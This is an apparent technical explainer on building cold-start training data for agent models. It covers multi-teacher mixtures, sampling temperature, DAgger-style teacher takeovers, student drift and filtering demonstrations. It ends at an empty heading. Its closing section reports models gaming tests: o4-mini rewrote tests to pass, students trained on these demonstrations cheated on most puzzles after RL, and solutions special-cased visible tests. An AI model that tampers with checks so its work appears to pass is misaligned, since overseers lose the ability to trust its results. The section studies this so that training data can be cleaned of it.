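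Some developers now compare how candidate teachers work before choosing one. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 100 sample tasks and chose DeepSeek because it sustained longer exchanges with the terminal, repeated itself less and completed more tasks. *AgentMath* (2025) went further by training a student on each candidate's solutions. The teacher that made more tool calls produced the better student, but the difference was less than half a question on each of two 30-question tests. With newer teachers, the choice of teacher may matter less than how the demonstrations are filtered. In *CLI-Universe*, switching from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Kimi-K2.6 raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score by 2.2 points, less than half the gain from removing failed attempts.

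## Is it better to take demonstrations from several models than from one?

Developers who use several teachers hope for three benefits. The teachers may solve different tasks, so the dataset covers more of them. They may take different routes to the same answer, which gives the student more to try during RL. They may also make different mistakes, which can cancel out when one student learns from all the teachers.

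The gain in coverage depends on how much the teachers' successes overlap. Suppose three teachers each solve half of the tasks. If their successes are independent, at least one of them solves 87.5% of the tasks. If they all solve the same half, the dataset covers no more tasks than it would with one teacher. Running a single teacher three times can also reach 87.5% if each attempt at each task has an independent 50% chance of success, but extra attempts don't help with tasks it can never solve.

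### How mistakes cancel out

Cancellation depends on the sampling temperature, $\tau$, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest choices. If the student has learned to give action $y$ a probability $p(y)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it chooses $y$ with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the student samples actions with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely actions, and near zero the student almost always picks the most likely one.

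If three teachers each choose the right action 80% of the time and each make a different mistake the other 20%, a student that learns their average gives the right action a probability of 80% and each mistake 6.7%. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares these probabilities and then rescales them. The square for the right action is 0.64 and the squares for the three mistakes total 0.013, so the student errs about 2% of the time. If all three teachers make the same mistake, it has a probability of 20% before squaring, and the student errs about 6% of the time.

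The difference grows over a long task. If a task takes ten such decisions and a single error fails it, each teacher succeeds 11% of the time. The student succeeds 81% of the time if the teachers make different mistakes, and 55% if they share a mistake.

The example assumes that the teachers agree on the right action. Often several actions are right, and if each teacher prefers a different one, the right actions split the vote. The student's error rates at a temperature of 0.5 then look like this:

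| | Different mistakes | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Same right action | 2% | 6% |
| A different right action each | 6% | 16% |

Varied routes therefore weaken the cancellation of mistakes, although developers hope to get both from the same mixture.

Lowering the student's temperature can also reduce a single teacher's mistakes, if they are random slips. If one teacher makes the same slip 20% of the time, its student makes it 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, as it would with three teachers that share the slip. Lowering the temperature doesn't correct a mistake the teacher makes every time, so if one teacher always gets the same 20% of decisions wrong, its student does too. If three teachers each always get a separate 20% wrong, two of them are right whenever the third is wrong. The student's error rate then falls to 12% at a temperature of 0.5 and to zero as the temperature approaches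 zero.

At a temperature of 1, the student errs 20% of the time in all of these examples. Developers often run RL at about that temperature because GRPO needs varied attempts. The student then starts RL making its teachers' mistakes at the full 20% rate, and training on the rewards has to remove them.

### When a student can beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give a formal account of models that outperform the experts they copy. A student $\hat{f}$ transcends its experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ if its average reward $R$ is higher than that of the best one:

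$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

They first prove that, in their setting, the student can't outperform the best expert at a temperature of 1. A student that copies the experts perfectly learns the average of their choices, so its reward is the average of their rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. A low enough temperature lets the student outperform the best expert if, and only if, its most likely choices would earn more than that expert does.

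They prove that this condition holds in two cases. In the first, a single expert is right except for errors spread evenly over all possible answers. In the second, each expert is perfect on its own kind of problem and guesses at random on the rest, and the test includes at least two kinds of problem. The proofs assume unlimited data and a student that can fit it perfectly. They also assume that all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally to each.

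Agents rarely meet the last two conditions. After a few steps, two teachers working on the same task have usually seen different things, so they have no common decision to vote on. Rejection sampling also makes their contributions unequal, which can help. If one teacher solves 90% of coding tasks and another solves 10%, nine in ten of the coding demonstrations come from the better one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this skill selection. It lets a student combine the knowledge of specialists if each tends to supply data within its own expertise.

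Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on chess by training small models on online games between players rated below a fixed limit. The models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature close to zero. The model trained with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from, which the researchers link to less diverse data.

Language-model teachers may also be less diverse than you would expect from their number. In the largest comparison of one teacher with several, nine of the twelve teachers were Qwen models or were built on one.

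### One to twelve teachers

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) made that comparison in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They kept the student, the tasks, the number of demonstrations and the RL the same, and changed only which models wrote the demonstrations. The students first trained on solutions to either 16 or 399 kinds of logic puzzle. In the main runs, they then trained on mathematics with RL.

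In one set of runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from one to five teachers. Crossing four multi-teacher mixtures with four mathematics tests and two puzzle collections gave 32 comparisons with a single teacher. The mixtures scored higher in all 32 at pass@1, by an average of 12.8 points. At pass@64, they scored higher in 27, tied in one and scored lower in four, with an average lead of 4.1 points.

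A separate set of runs compared one teacher with twelve for a 4-billion-parameter student. These are the results with 399 kinds of puzzle:

| Test | One teacher, pass@1 | Twelve teachers, pass@1 | One teacher, pass@64 | Twelve teachers, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 19% | 47% | 53% |
| AIME 2025 | 11% | 19% | 40% | 53% |
| MATH-500 | 46% | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Minerva | 17% | 31% | 53% | 61% |

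Mistakes directly canceling out can't explain these leads, because the researchers ran the tests at a temperature of 1. The students had already been through RL before the tests, so the mixtures more likely helped by giving RL better material to select from.

The 32 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem. They come from ten training runs, only two of which used a single teacher, and both used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. If this model was a poor match for the student, as some teachers are, every comparison would favour the mixtures.

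The choice of teachers seems to matter as well as their number. When the same students practised a different set of puzzles during RL instead of mathematics, the two-teacher students averaged 30.4% at pass@1 on the mathematics tests, while the five-teacher students averaged 21.5%. Much of the gain in that case could have come from adding Qwen3-8B, the second teacher on the list. Testing this would require training a student on each teacher's demonstrations alone. The researchers did try one other single teacher, Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of twelve teachers gave better results on puzzles, but they present this as a comparison of two complete recipes, not as a test of the number of teachers.

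### Varied routes from a single teacher

The same researchers also ran a control that separates the variety of the solutions from the number of teachers. One model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote about 246,000 correct solutions. From these they selected two datasets of equal size, one with varied routes and one with similar routes:

1. A program splits each solution into steps and labels them by type, such as computation, checking, backtracking or breaking the problem into parts.
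2. It turns the frequency, order and branching of the steps into a list of numbers, which serves as the solution's fingerprint.
3. It groups similar fingerprints into clusters.
4. For the varied set, it repeatedly takes the solution in each cluster that is farthest from those it has already chosen. For the similar set, it takes the solutions closest to the average in each subject.

After identical RL, the student trained on varied routes scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher at pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics competitions. The lead appeared with 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 demonstrations. So a developer can get at least some of the benefit of varied routes without a second teacher.

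That lead may overstate the benefit of the method, because the similar set is deliberately narrow and choosing solutions at random would already give more variety. On three public collections of reasoning data, the method's average scores were only 1.2% to 10.8% higher, in relative terms, than those of random selection and several other ways of choosing examples. For a score of 50%, that is a gain of 0.6 to 5.4 points. The method also chooses among solutions to many different problems, so the varied and similar sets may differ in the problems they cover as well as in the variety of their solutions.

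Zhang, Wu and Li think varied routes help because they give RL more groups of attempts with both passes and failures. Before RL, they had two students attempt 64 mathematics problems eight times each. The student trained on varied routes had mixed results on 35 problems, compared with 30 for the one trained on similar routes and 33 for the original model. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than the similar-route student's, which fits the pattern of cold starts that look worse before RL and better after it. But the gap between the students is only five problems, and the researchers did not test whether equalising the number of mixed groups would remove the advantage.

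If varied routes mainly help a student solve problems it otherwise couldn't, its lead should grow with the number of attempts until both students solve most of the problems. With several teachers, the lead did grow on a set of mathematics problems that require combining skills. When the cold start contained 399 kinds of puzzle, the mixtures' average lead on that set rose from 3.2 points at pass@1 to 15.4 at pass@64. In the 32 comparisons above, however, the lead shrank with more attempts. Some of those students may have benefited more from becoming reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

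Most of these tasks are puzzles or mathematics, solved in a single reply. Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a warehouse, is the closest to an agent's work because a solution is a series of actions and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. With 64 attempts per board, a student trained on varied routes solved 53.6% of 500 new boards, compared with 31.4% for one trained on similar routes. But the students wrote out their moves without seeing the result of each one, so they never had to respond to an unexpected observation. These experiments also included only one training run for each version of the data.

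### A mixture that started behind

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *TelecomGPT-R1* that a dataset from several teachers looked worse than one from a single teacher until RL was applied. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer telecommunications questions, using either one general-purpose teacher or a mixture of teachers. They then applied RL with a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer gets the same reward. The TeleMath benchmark tests calculations, and TeleLogs tests whether the model can find the cause of faults in a 5G network.

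| Demonstrations | TeleMath after SFT | TeleLogs after SFT | TeleMath after RL | TeleLogs after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 72.0% | 59.0% | 65.2% | 72.9% |
| Several teachers | 68.0% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

On TeleLogs, the multi-teacher student scored 17 points lower than the one-teacher student after SFT but about two points higher after RL. On TeleMath, RL made the one-teacher student worse.

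Wang, Wu and colleagues credit teacher diversity, arguing that a single teacher leads the student to overfit to a narrow style of explanation. But the one-teacher dataset also used one generic prompt for every question, while the multi-teacher dataset used a separate method for each kind of question. For calculations, a program reran the teacher's Python code and checked the answer. For network faults, the demonstrations followed a fixed set of diagnostic rules.

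Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers cite the same scores as evidence that these tailored methods matter. Either explanation could be right, and the tailored methods seem particularly likely to help with faults, where the rewards also depended on the diagnostic rules. Separating the two explanations would take one run with several teachers and the generic prompt, and another with one teacher and the tailored methods.

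### The costs of mixing

Demonstrations from different teachers often have different formats. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 public datasets for training agents. Some record a web page as raw HTML, and others as a simplified outline of its buttons and text. Some agents act by calling functions, while others write code. The average length of an attempt ranges from 1 to 26.8 turns across the datasets. The share of function calls that come with an explanation ranges from none in one dataset to all in several others.

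A student that copies all of these unchanged could learn to write calls that its own software can't run. A mismatch in when to reason and when to act can be just as damaging, as o3-mini's demonstrations showed. Song and colleagues therefore convert every dataset to a shared format with three types of action and two types of observation, then convert that to the format the student needs. For 13 datasets and three agent systems, this takes 16 converters instead of 39.

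They report that training on the combined data worked significantly better than training on individual datasets. This is evidence for mixing datasets in agent training, but the datasets differ in their tasks and tools as well as in who produced the demonstrations. Raoof and colleagues also found that combining more task sources doesn't always help.

Demonstrations in a shared format can still differ in strategy. Suppose one teacher fixes software bugs by writing a new test that reproduces the bug, editing the code and running the new test. Another reads the code closely, edits it and runs the existing tests. Both strategies work, but a student trained on both could skip the new test, like the second teacher, and the existing tests, like the first. It would then finish without checking the fix.

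The student can avoid mixing strategies if its history shows which one it has been following. But if it must make five later choices that fit its first one, and gets each right 90% of the time, it will stick to one strategy throughout only 59% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature helps if the history favours one strategy, but not if the student considers both equally likely.

Switching between models partway through a demonstration isn't necessarily harmful. In another experiment, Zhang, Wu and Li had up to four models take turns writing each solution, in pieces of up to 1,024 tokens. The task was to work out the final state of a short program. After RL, a student trained on these relay solutions solved 33.0% of new problems within 64 attempts, compared with 8.2% for a student trained on solutions from Qwen3-8B alone. The relay included models with up to 32 billion parameters, so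 stronger teachers could explain much of the gain. Each model could also read what the others had written before continuing, and an automatic check discarded solutions with a wrong final state, whereas a student that switches between two strategies has neither safeguard.

The benefit of relay solutions may also depend on the student. On difficult mathematics problems, they raised a 4-billion-parameter student's pass@64 from 21.7% to 33.3%, but for a 14-billion-parameter student, the lead was only four problems out of 300.

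### Two agents with more than one possible teacher

Agent developers sometimes name several teachers without testing whether the combination helps. In *VideoZoomer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos by requesting closer looks at up to four short clips. The method description lists GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as example teachers, but according to an appendix, the demonstrations for the main experiments came from Gemini alone.

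Ding and colleagues trained a separate student on each teacher's demonstrations, then gave both students the same RL. The student trained on Gemini's demonstrations scored higher on eight of nine measures, including VideoMME (65.2% versus 61.6%). The researchers noticed more variety in Gemini's reasoning and tool use, which fits the argument for varied routes, but they didn't measure that variety. They also didn't train a student on both teachers' demonstrations combined.

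They also drew variety from the student's own mistakes. A student trained only on Gemini's successful attempts tended to zoom in once and answer, whether or not the clip helped. So the researchers collected the student's wrong attempts and asked the teacher to explain and correct them. When the cold-start data included these corrections, the student averaged nearly two calls after RL, compared with about one without them. Its VideoMME score was 65.2% instead of 58.7%, with the same amount of SFT data. However, its score on a test of lecture videos was about two points lower with the corrections.

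*KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real mixture of models. It trains a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a large database of facts. Earlier developers often built demonstrations by breaking the correct database query into steps, which showed the student one ideal route with no errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead had strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, explore the database and make several attempts at each question. They kept an attempt only if it found a correct answer and all its answers appeared in the search results.

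The cold-start data included up to three attempts per question, so the agent could see more than one way to answer it, but contained only 1,702 examples in total. On GrailQA, a test that includes unfamiliar kinds of question, the agent scored 63.1% after the cold start and 80.5% after RL. During RL, it first tried a wider variety of queries for each question, then settled on the more reliable ones.

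A developer would hope to see this pattern from varied demonstrations, but the experiments don't show that using two teachers caused it. The researchers tested different rewards, the effect of removing RL and the balance of question types. They did not train a student on either teacher's attempts alone, and they don't report how many demonstrations came from each. Several attempts by one teacher, filtered the same way, might have worked just as well.

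## What happens when the student copies mistakes or meets situations the teacher never showed?

Mixing teachers can cancel some of their mistakes, but two problems remain no matter how many teachers a developer uses. The demonstrations may contain bad steps, which the student learns to repeat. Even flawless demonstrations can leave the student stuck after a mistake of its own. For example, if the teacher always opens the right file, the student never sees what to do after opening the wrong one.

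Removing every attempt that contains an error gives the student fewer mistakes to copy, but it can also leave the student less prepared for unfamiliar situations, because it removes the examples of recovery that the student needs to see.

### Bad steps in the demonstrations

Repetitive demonstrations caused the student model for *HaPRL*, the image-search agent, to loop, even in versions with a low training loss, so the developers dropped 700 of the 6,757 trajectories.

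The paper doesn't test the filter by itself, and one of its comparisons raises doubts about how much the filter helped. An alternative cold start kept all 7,267 original trajectories, masked any turns past the agent's limit of six, and stopped after two passes over the data instead of five. A 4-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 39.8% on six tests, compared with 31.4% after training on the filtered data. Stopping early may have kept the student from absorbing the repetition, or the repetition may have done less harm than the extra passes.

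Dropping a flawed trajectory also discards the good steps around the flaw. Masking is more selective. It multiplies the loss on each token by a number $m_j$, which is 1 for tokens the student should copy and 0 for the rest:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h_j), \qquad Z = \sum_j m_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th token and $h_j$ is everything before it. *Look Back to Move Forward*, a paper on an image-editing agent, sets the mask to 0 for edits that made the picture worse.

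From 800 prompts, the developers selected 3,473 actions for the student to copy. After SFT, the student's score on GenEval2, a test of complex image prompts, rose from 49.7 to 81.5 out of 100. Their main results don't include a run without the mask, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the mask. The method also needs a way to identify bad steps. Here an automatic check scored every picture, but a coding agent doesn't get a score like that each time it edits a file.

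A masked mistake stays in the history, and failures in the history can lower performance. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of the attempts in which every action was valid, but only 6.7% of those in which failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks cause more failures, so this gap alone doesn't show that the failed actions and error messages lower performance.

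To separate the two, the researchers paused attempts partway and added invalid actions with their error messages. The state of the simulated house and the number of actions left stayed the same. For comparison, they added neutral text of the same length. These are the changes in success rate, in percentage points, when they added the text a quarter of the way through:

| Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
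|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |

Halfway through an attempt, the difference was 2.0 to 3.0 points. When two or three turns were added, most of the loss came just from having more text to read.

These measurements come from agents in use, so they don't show whether masked mistakes make good training data. Masking could reduce the harm from failures, because it gives the student examples of acting well after one. Testing this would require training two students, one with the failed steps kept in the history and one with them deleted.

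### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a student makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps. It completes a 50-step task 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). If it could recover from four in five of those mistakes, only 0.4% of its steps would be fatal, and it would succeed 82% of the time. The longer the task, the more recovery matters:

| Steps in the task | No recovery | Recovers from four in five |
|---|---|---|
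| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% |

This assumes the student is as reliable after a recovery as it was before the mistake. In practice, one mistake can lead to others. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the task's length.

The worst case is easy to work out. A student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it stays in situations like the teacher's. Its first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. In a task of $T$ steps, a first mistake at step $t$ then means $T - t + 1$ wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

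$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

When mistakes spread to later steps, an error rate of 0.1% per step leads to about 1.3 wrong steps in a 50-step task and about 5 in a 100-step task. Without this spread, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.1.

The classic remedy is an algorithm from 2011 called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapt it to language models. In round $i$, a mixture of the teacher and the student carries out the task:

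$$\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_{\text{teacher}} + (1 - \beta_i)\,\pi_{\text{student}}$$

The teacher's share, $\beta_i$, usually shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The algorithm records what the teacher would do in every situation the mixture reaches, even when the student acts. It adds these answers to the data from earlier rounds and retrains the student. The student therefore learns from situations that its own mistakes led to, and in favourable cases the error grows only in proportion to the task's length. However, the teacher must be able to recover from those mistakes, which it can't do if, for example, an agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

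A later analysis, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), narrows the case against plain copying. It shows that with the kind of loss SFT uses, the number of demonstrations a student needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, which can make up for the extra chances to go wrong. The result holds if the total reward has a fixed limit, as it does in a pass-or-fail task, and if the student can represent the teacher's policy. A 4-billion-parameter student may not be able to represent the policy of a far larger model, so the growth in errors could still matter for cold starts.

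### How far students drift

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far two students drifted from their teacher, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned to fix software bugs by copying the teacher. The researchers ran the students and the teacher 50 times each on ten bugs and used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers. The distance between the students' histories and the teacher's rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30, then kept growing. The teacher's attempts stayed close to each other throughout.

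Demonstrations offer less guidance when the student's history differs from the teacher's, even if it is no worse, as when the student just does things in another order. Li and colleagues found that more copying doesn't necessarily help. They compared the probabilities that a 4-billion-parameter student and its teacher gave to possible next tokens during the student's own attempts. The gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued.

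Drift may also help explain why the three student models Zeng and colleagues trained got worse at shopping in WebShop after copying their teacher. They kept searching until they ran out of turns. Once a student has searched for longer than the teacher ever did, no demonstration shows it how to stop, and a history full of searches may make it more likely to search again. Yet the same teacher's trajectories helped all three students serve airline and retail customers.

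Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), in which the teacher reviews the student's own attempts. A wrong step stays in the history, followed by a fixed prompt for an explanation and a better action. The student learns to write the teacher's critique and then the corrected action. In an invented example, the student clicks "Buy Now" on a shirt without choosing a size. The critique is that the customer asked for a medium, and the corrected action is to select that size. In use, the student receives no such prompts and acts normally.

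| Student | WebShop: before | Copying | CAFT | Airline and retail: before | Copying | CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% | 24.5% | 50.4% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% | 42.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% | 47.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |

CAFT avoided the collapse on WebShop, but on airline and retail tasks copying worked slightly better for both Gemma students.

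The teacher also had the advantage of seeing the reference actions and grading criteria when it wrote critiques. Without that information, CAFT's scores on airline and retail tasks fell to 34.2%, 44.7% and 57.7%, which is well below plain copying for the two Gemma students but still above it for Nemotron. CAFT may therefore depend on this information as much as on targeting the student's own mistakes.

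The explanations themselves do seem to help. CAFT beat training on only the corrected actions, based on the same privileged reviews, in all eight combinations of student and task tested, including two in which the 31-billion-parameter teacher was also the student. Its average lead was 8.4 points, or 5.6 without one case in which it led by 27. Students that learned to write only the critique also beat students that learned only the corrected action. The researchers have no theoretical account of why explaining a mistake should improve the next action so much.

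### Letting the teacher take over

Another approach is to let the teacher act in the situations the student reaches. Following DAgger exactly takes a lot of compute with language models. Lauffer points out in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that asking the teacher for one action at a time means reprocessing the whole history at each step. Unit tests also can't check a single action.

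Lauffer and colleagues therefore switch models only once per attempt. The student starts fixing a bug, and the teacher takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes the job. In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the teacher finds and fixes it. The researchers keep attempts that pass the unit tests and train only on the teacher's turns.

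On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, their 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% before this training, 36.0% after training on 3,000 full demonstrations, and 40.0% after training on 2,000 full demonstrations and 961 takeovers. Early experiments had also suggested that a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. In CAFT, a half-and-half mixture of critiques and full demonstrations also beat either alone for the two Gemma students on airline and retail tasks, but it hurt Nemotron's performance.

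Without masking, the larger student also learned from its own turns before the takeover and solved only 31.8%, barely more than before training. Masking made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student.

Loops lowered scores here too, even when they came from attempts that passed every test. The researchers removed any attempt in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data (45 attempts), but leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%. They made up 8.5% of the smaller student's data, and leaving them in lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software bugs, from 17% to 11%. This is more direct evidence of harm from repetition than *HaPRL* provides, because only the filter changed.

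The teacher may not need to finish the task at all. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) lets it take over for only one to five steps and keeps the result whether or not the attempt succeeds. How long the teacher should continue depends partly on how providers charge. Text that a model has just processed costs about a tenth as much to process again, and each token the model writes costs four or five times as much as a new token it reads. In an invented example, the student's history is 10,000 tokens long. At each step the teacher writes 300 tokens and the tool returns 700. If new input costs 1 unit per token, earlier input 0.1 and output 5, the costs are:

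| Teacher step | New input | Earlier input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 11,500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,600 |

Three consecutive steps take 18,600 units, only 62% more than one step. Three single steps from three different histories of this length would take 34,500 units.

On 70 command-line tasks, three-step takeovers by the teacher beat an 8-billion-parameter student's best result from plain copying, which used a much larger set of demonstrations. The lead was 5.4 points, though the uncertainty is large (95% interval 0.4 to 10.4), and the cost of running the teacher fell by 83%. Three steps also beat one step by 7.8 points. On HotpotQA, where a 3-billion-parameter student answers questions by searching Wikipedia, two-step takeovers beat the best plain copying by only 0.5 points and cost 20% less. In ALFWorld,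 a 0.5-billion-parameter student clearly improved only when takeovers ran to the end of the task, and even then its lead over the best plain copying was within the noise.

Discarding the teacher's failed continuations made no clear difference on HotpotQA or ALFWorld. Calling the teacher only when the student's attempt had failed was a better way to save money, reducing the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. When the researchers kept successful continuations and trimmed their later steps, accuracy stayed within 0.14 points of the result from unfiltered continuations that ran to the end. They suspect that those later steps often come from a teacher that was itself struggling.

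Li and colleagues stay closest to the original DAgger. At each turn, chance decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher's share falls over the course of training. They also tried a single switch from student to teacher, much as Lauffer and colleagues do, with the switch coming later as training went on. These are the scores on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified bugs:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
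|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Full demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher scores each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One switch to the teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random turns, with the teacher gradually withdrawn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Gradually withdrawing the teacher's help beat full demonstrations by 4.4 and 6.4 points. Its advantage over letting the student act alone was clearest early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-bug subset with the teacher's help and 13% without it. This may be because an untrained student makes mistakes before it reaches anything worth learning.

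The drawback is that the teacher has to answer at every turn, even when the student acts. Li and colleagues used an open 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher and do not report what a commercial one would cost. For a developer who pays by the token, having the teacher take over for a few steps at a time looks like the cheaper way to start. The methods were tested with different students, teachers and tests, so we can't tell from their gains which is best.

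### Recovery before RL

These remedies are still useful with RL, which also trains the student on its own situations but can only reward a recovery that the student makes. In the 200-step example above, a student that never recovers succeeds 2% of the time, and only about 13% of its groups of eight attempts would give GRPO a training signal. If the student recovered from four in five mistakes, nearly all of the groups would provide one.

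Takeovers can also improve a student with less compute than RL. On HotpotQA, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares one-step takeovers with two forms of RL, starting from the same student. Collecting the takeovers and training on them took the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the two forms of RL needed 1.67 and 2.09 hours to pass the same score. An earlier abstract of the paper also reports, without figures, that students trained on takeovers improved faster in the early part of a later RL stage.

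RL doesn't necessarily make up for a weak cold start. When RL rewarded correct answers, the *HaPRL* student with the weaker cold start rose from 31.4% to 34.0%, while the one with the gentler cold start rose from 39.8% to 43.2%. The gap between them grew slightly. The weaker student also remained below the 40.1% that the original model scored without using the cropping tool.

Zeng and colleagues test most directly whether learning from its own mistakes prepares a student for RL better than copying a teacher does. On airline and retail tasks, copying had raised the reward during RL but not the success rate on held-out tasks. RL starting from CAFT reached a held-out success rate about five points higher than RL starting from either the copied demonstrations or the original model, and it matched the best result of RL from the original model after only about 60 of the 300 steps. The researchers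 tested only one student, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which was also the only one of the three small students for which CAFT had beaten copying on these tasks before RL.

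## Can a teacher's unwanted habits pass through the filters?

A filter that checks only the outcome keeps an attempt that passed by tampering with its tests. Even a careful check of every step can miss a teacher's mild preference that only shows up across thousands of steps.

Suppose a teacher often chooses between two acceptable commands and picks the riskier one 52% of the time instead of 50%. In a trajectory with 20 such choices, it picks the riskier command 10.4 times on average instead of 10, a difference no judge would notice. Across 500 trajectories, the expected count is 5,200 instead of 5,000, which is four standard deviations above an even split. A student trained on the whole dataset can learn that preference even though every step is acceptable.

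### Cheating that passes the tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game Countdown into a coding task. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another. It can solve the puzzle or edit either file so that the test passes anyway. The researchers detect such edits by checking the answer against the original puzzle.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 demonstrations. When it couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test to accept anything. The researchers kept the 15,599 attempts that passed, and about 1.2% of those were cheats.

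With direct RL, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers gave the others a cold start on the filtered demonstrations. Cheating was still close to zero after SFT, but in several models it rose sharply within 100 steps of RL. A 7B Qwen2.5 model ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

When the researchers removed the cheating demonstrations before SFT and repeated the RL on the Qwen model, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. So a small number of bad demonstrations caused the problem, and a check right after the cold start would probably have missed it.

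For smaller students, the share of cheats in the demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model cheated less than 20% of the time after the original cold start, which included roughly 190 cheats. It cheated about 80% of the time after a cold start on 2,000 demonstrations that included 100 cheats.

The student, a 7-billion-parameter model, also copied the teacher's method and almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number instead. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the student cheated by writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. According to an LLM judge, the share of its passing solutions that did this rose from 3% before training to 38% after RL.

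### Training only on honest answers

Removing every cheat from the demonstrations may not be enough if the reasoning still focuses on cheating. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one, and it wrote such a special case 28% of the time.

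The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. They inspected the data by hand and caught two or three cheats that the LLM judge had missed. They then trained the same model on the 146 remaining examples, without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

After training, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the prompt in the training data. The honest solutions probably taught the model to think about cheating when it normally wouldn't. Half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as incorrect. In one example, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect test before writing the right code.

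Training on the same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, leaving out the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Training on the code alone would show whether the reasoning was responsible, but the researchers didn't do this.

This experiment is small, with single replies and no RL, but the change of prompt is relevant to cold starts because developers often give a teacher instructions that the student won't have. Removing those instructions is a sensible way to clean the data. If they put too much weight on passing tests, though, the student can still learn that emphasis from the demonstrations.

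### Traits hidden in numbers

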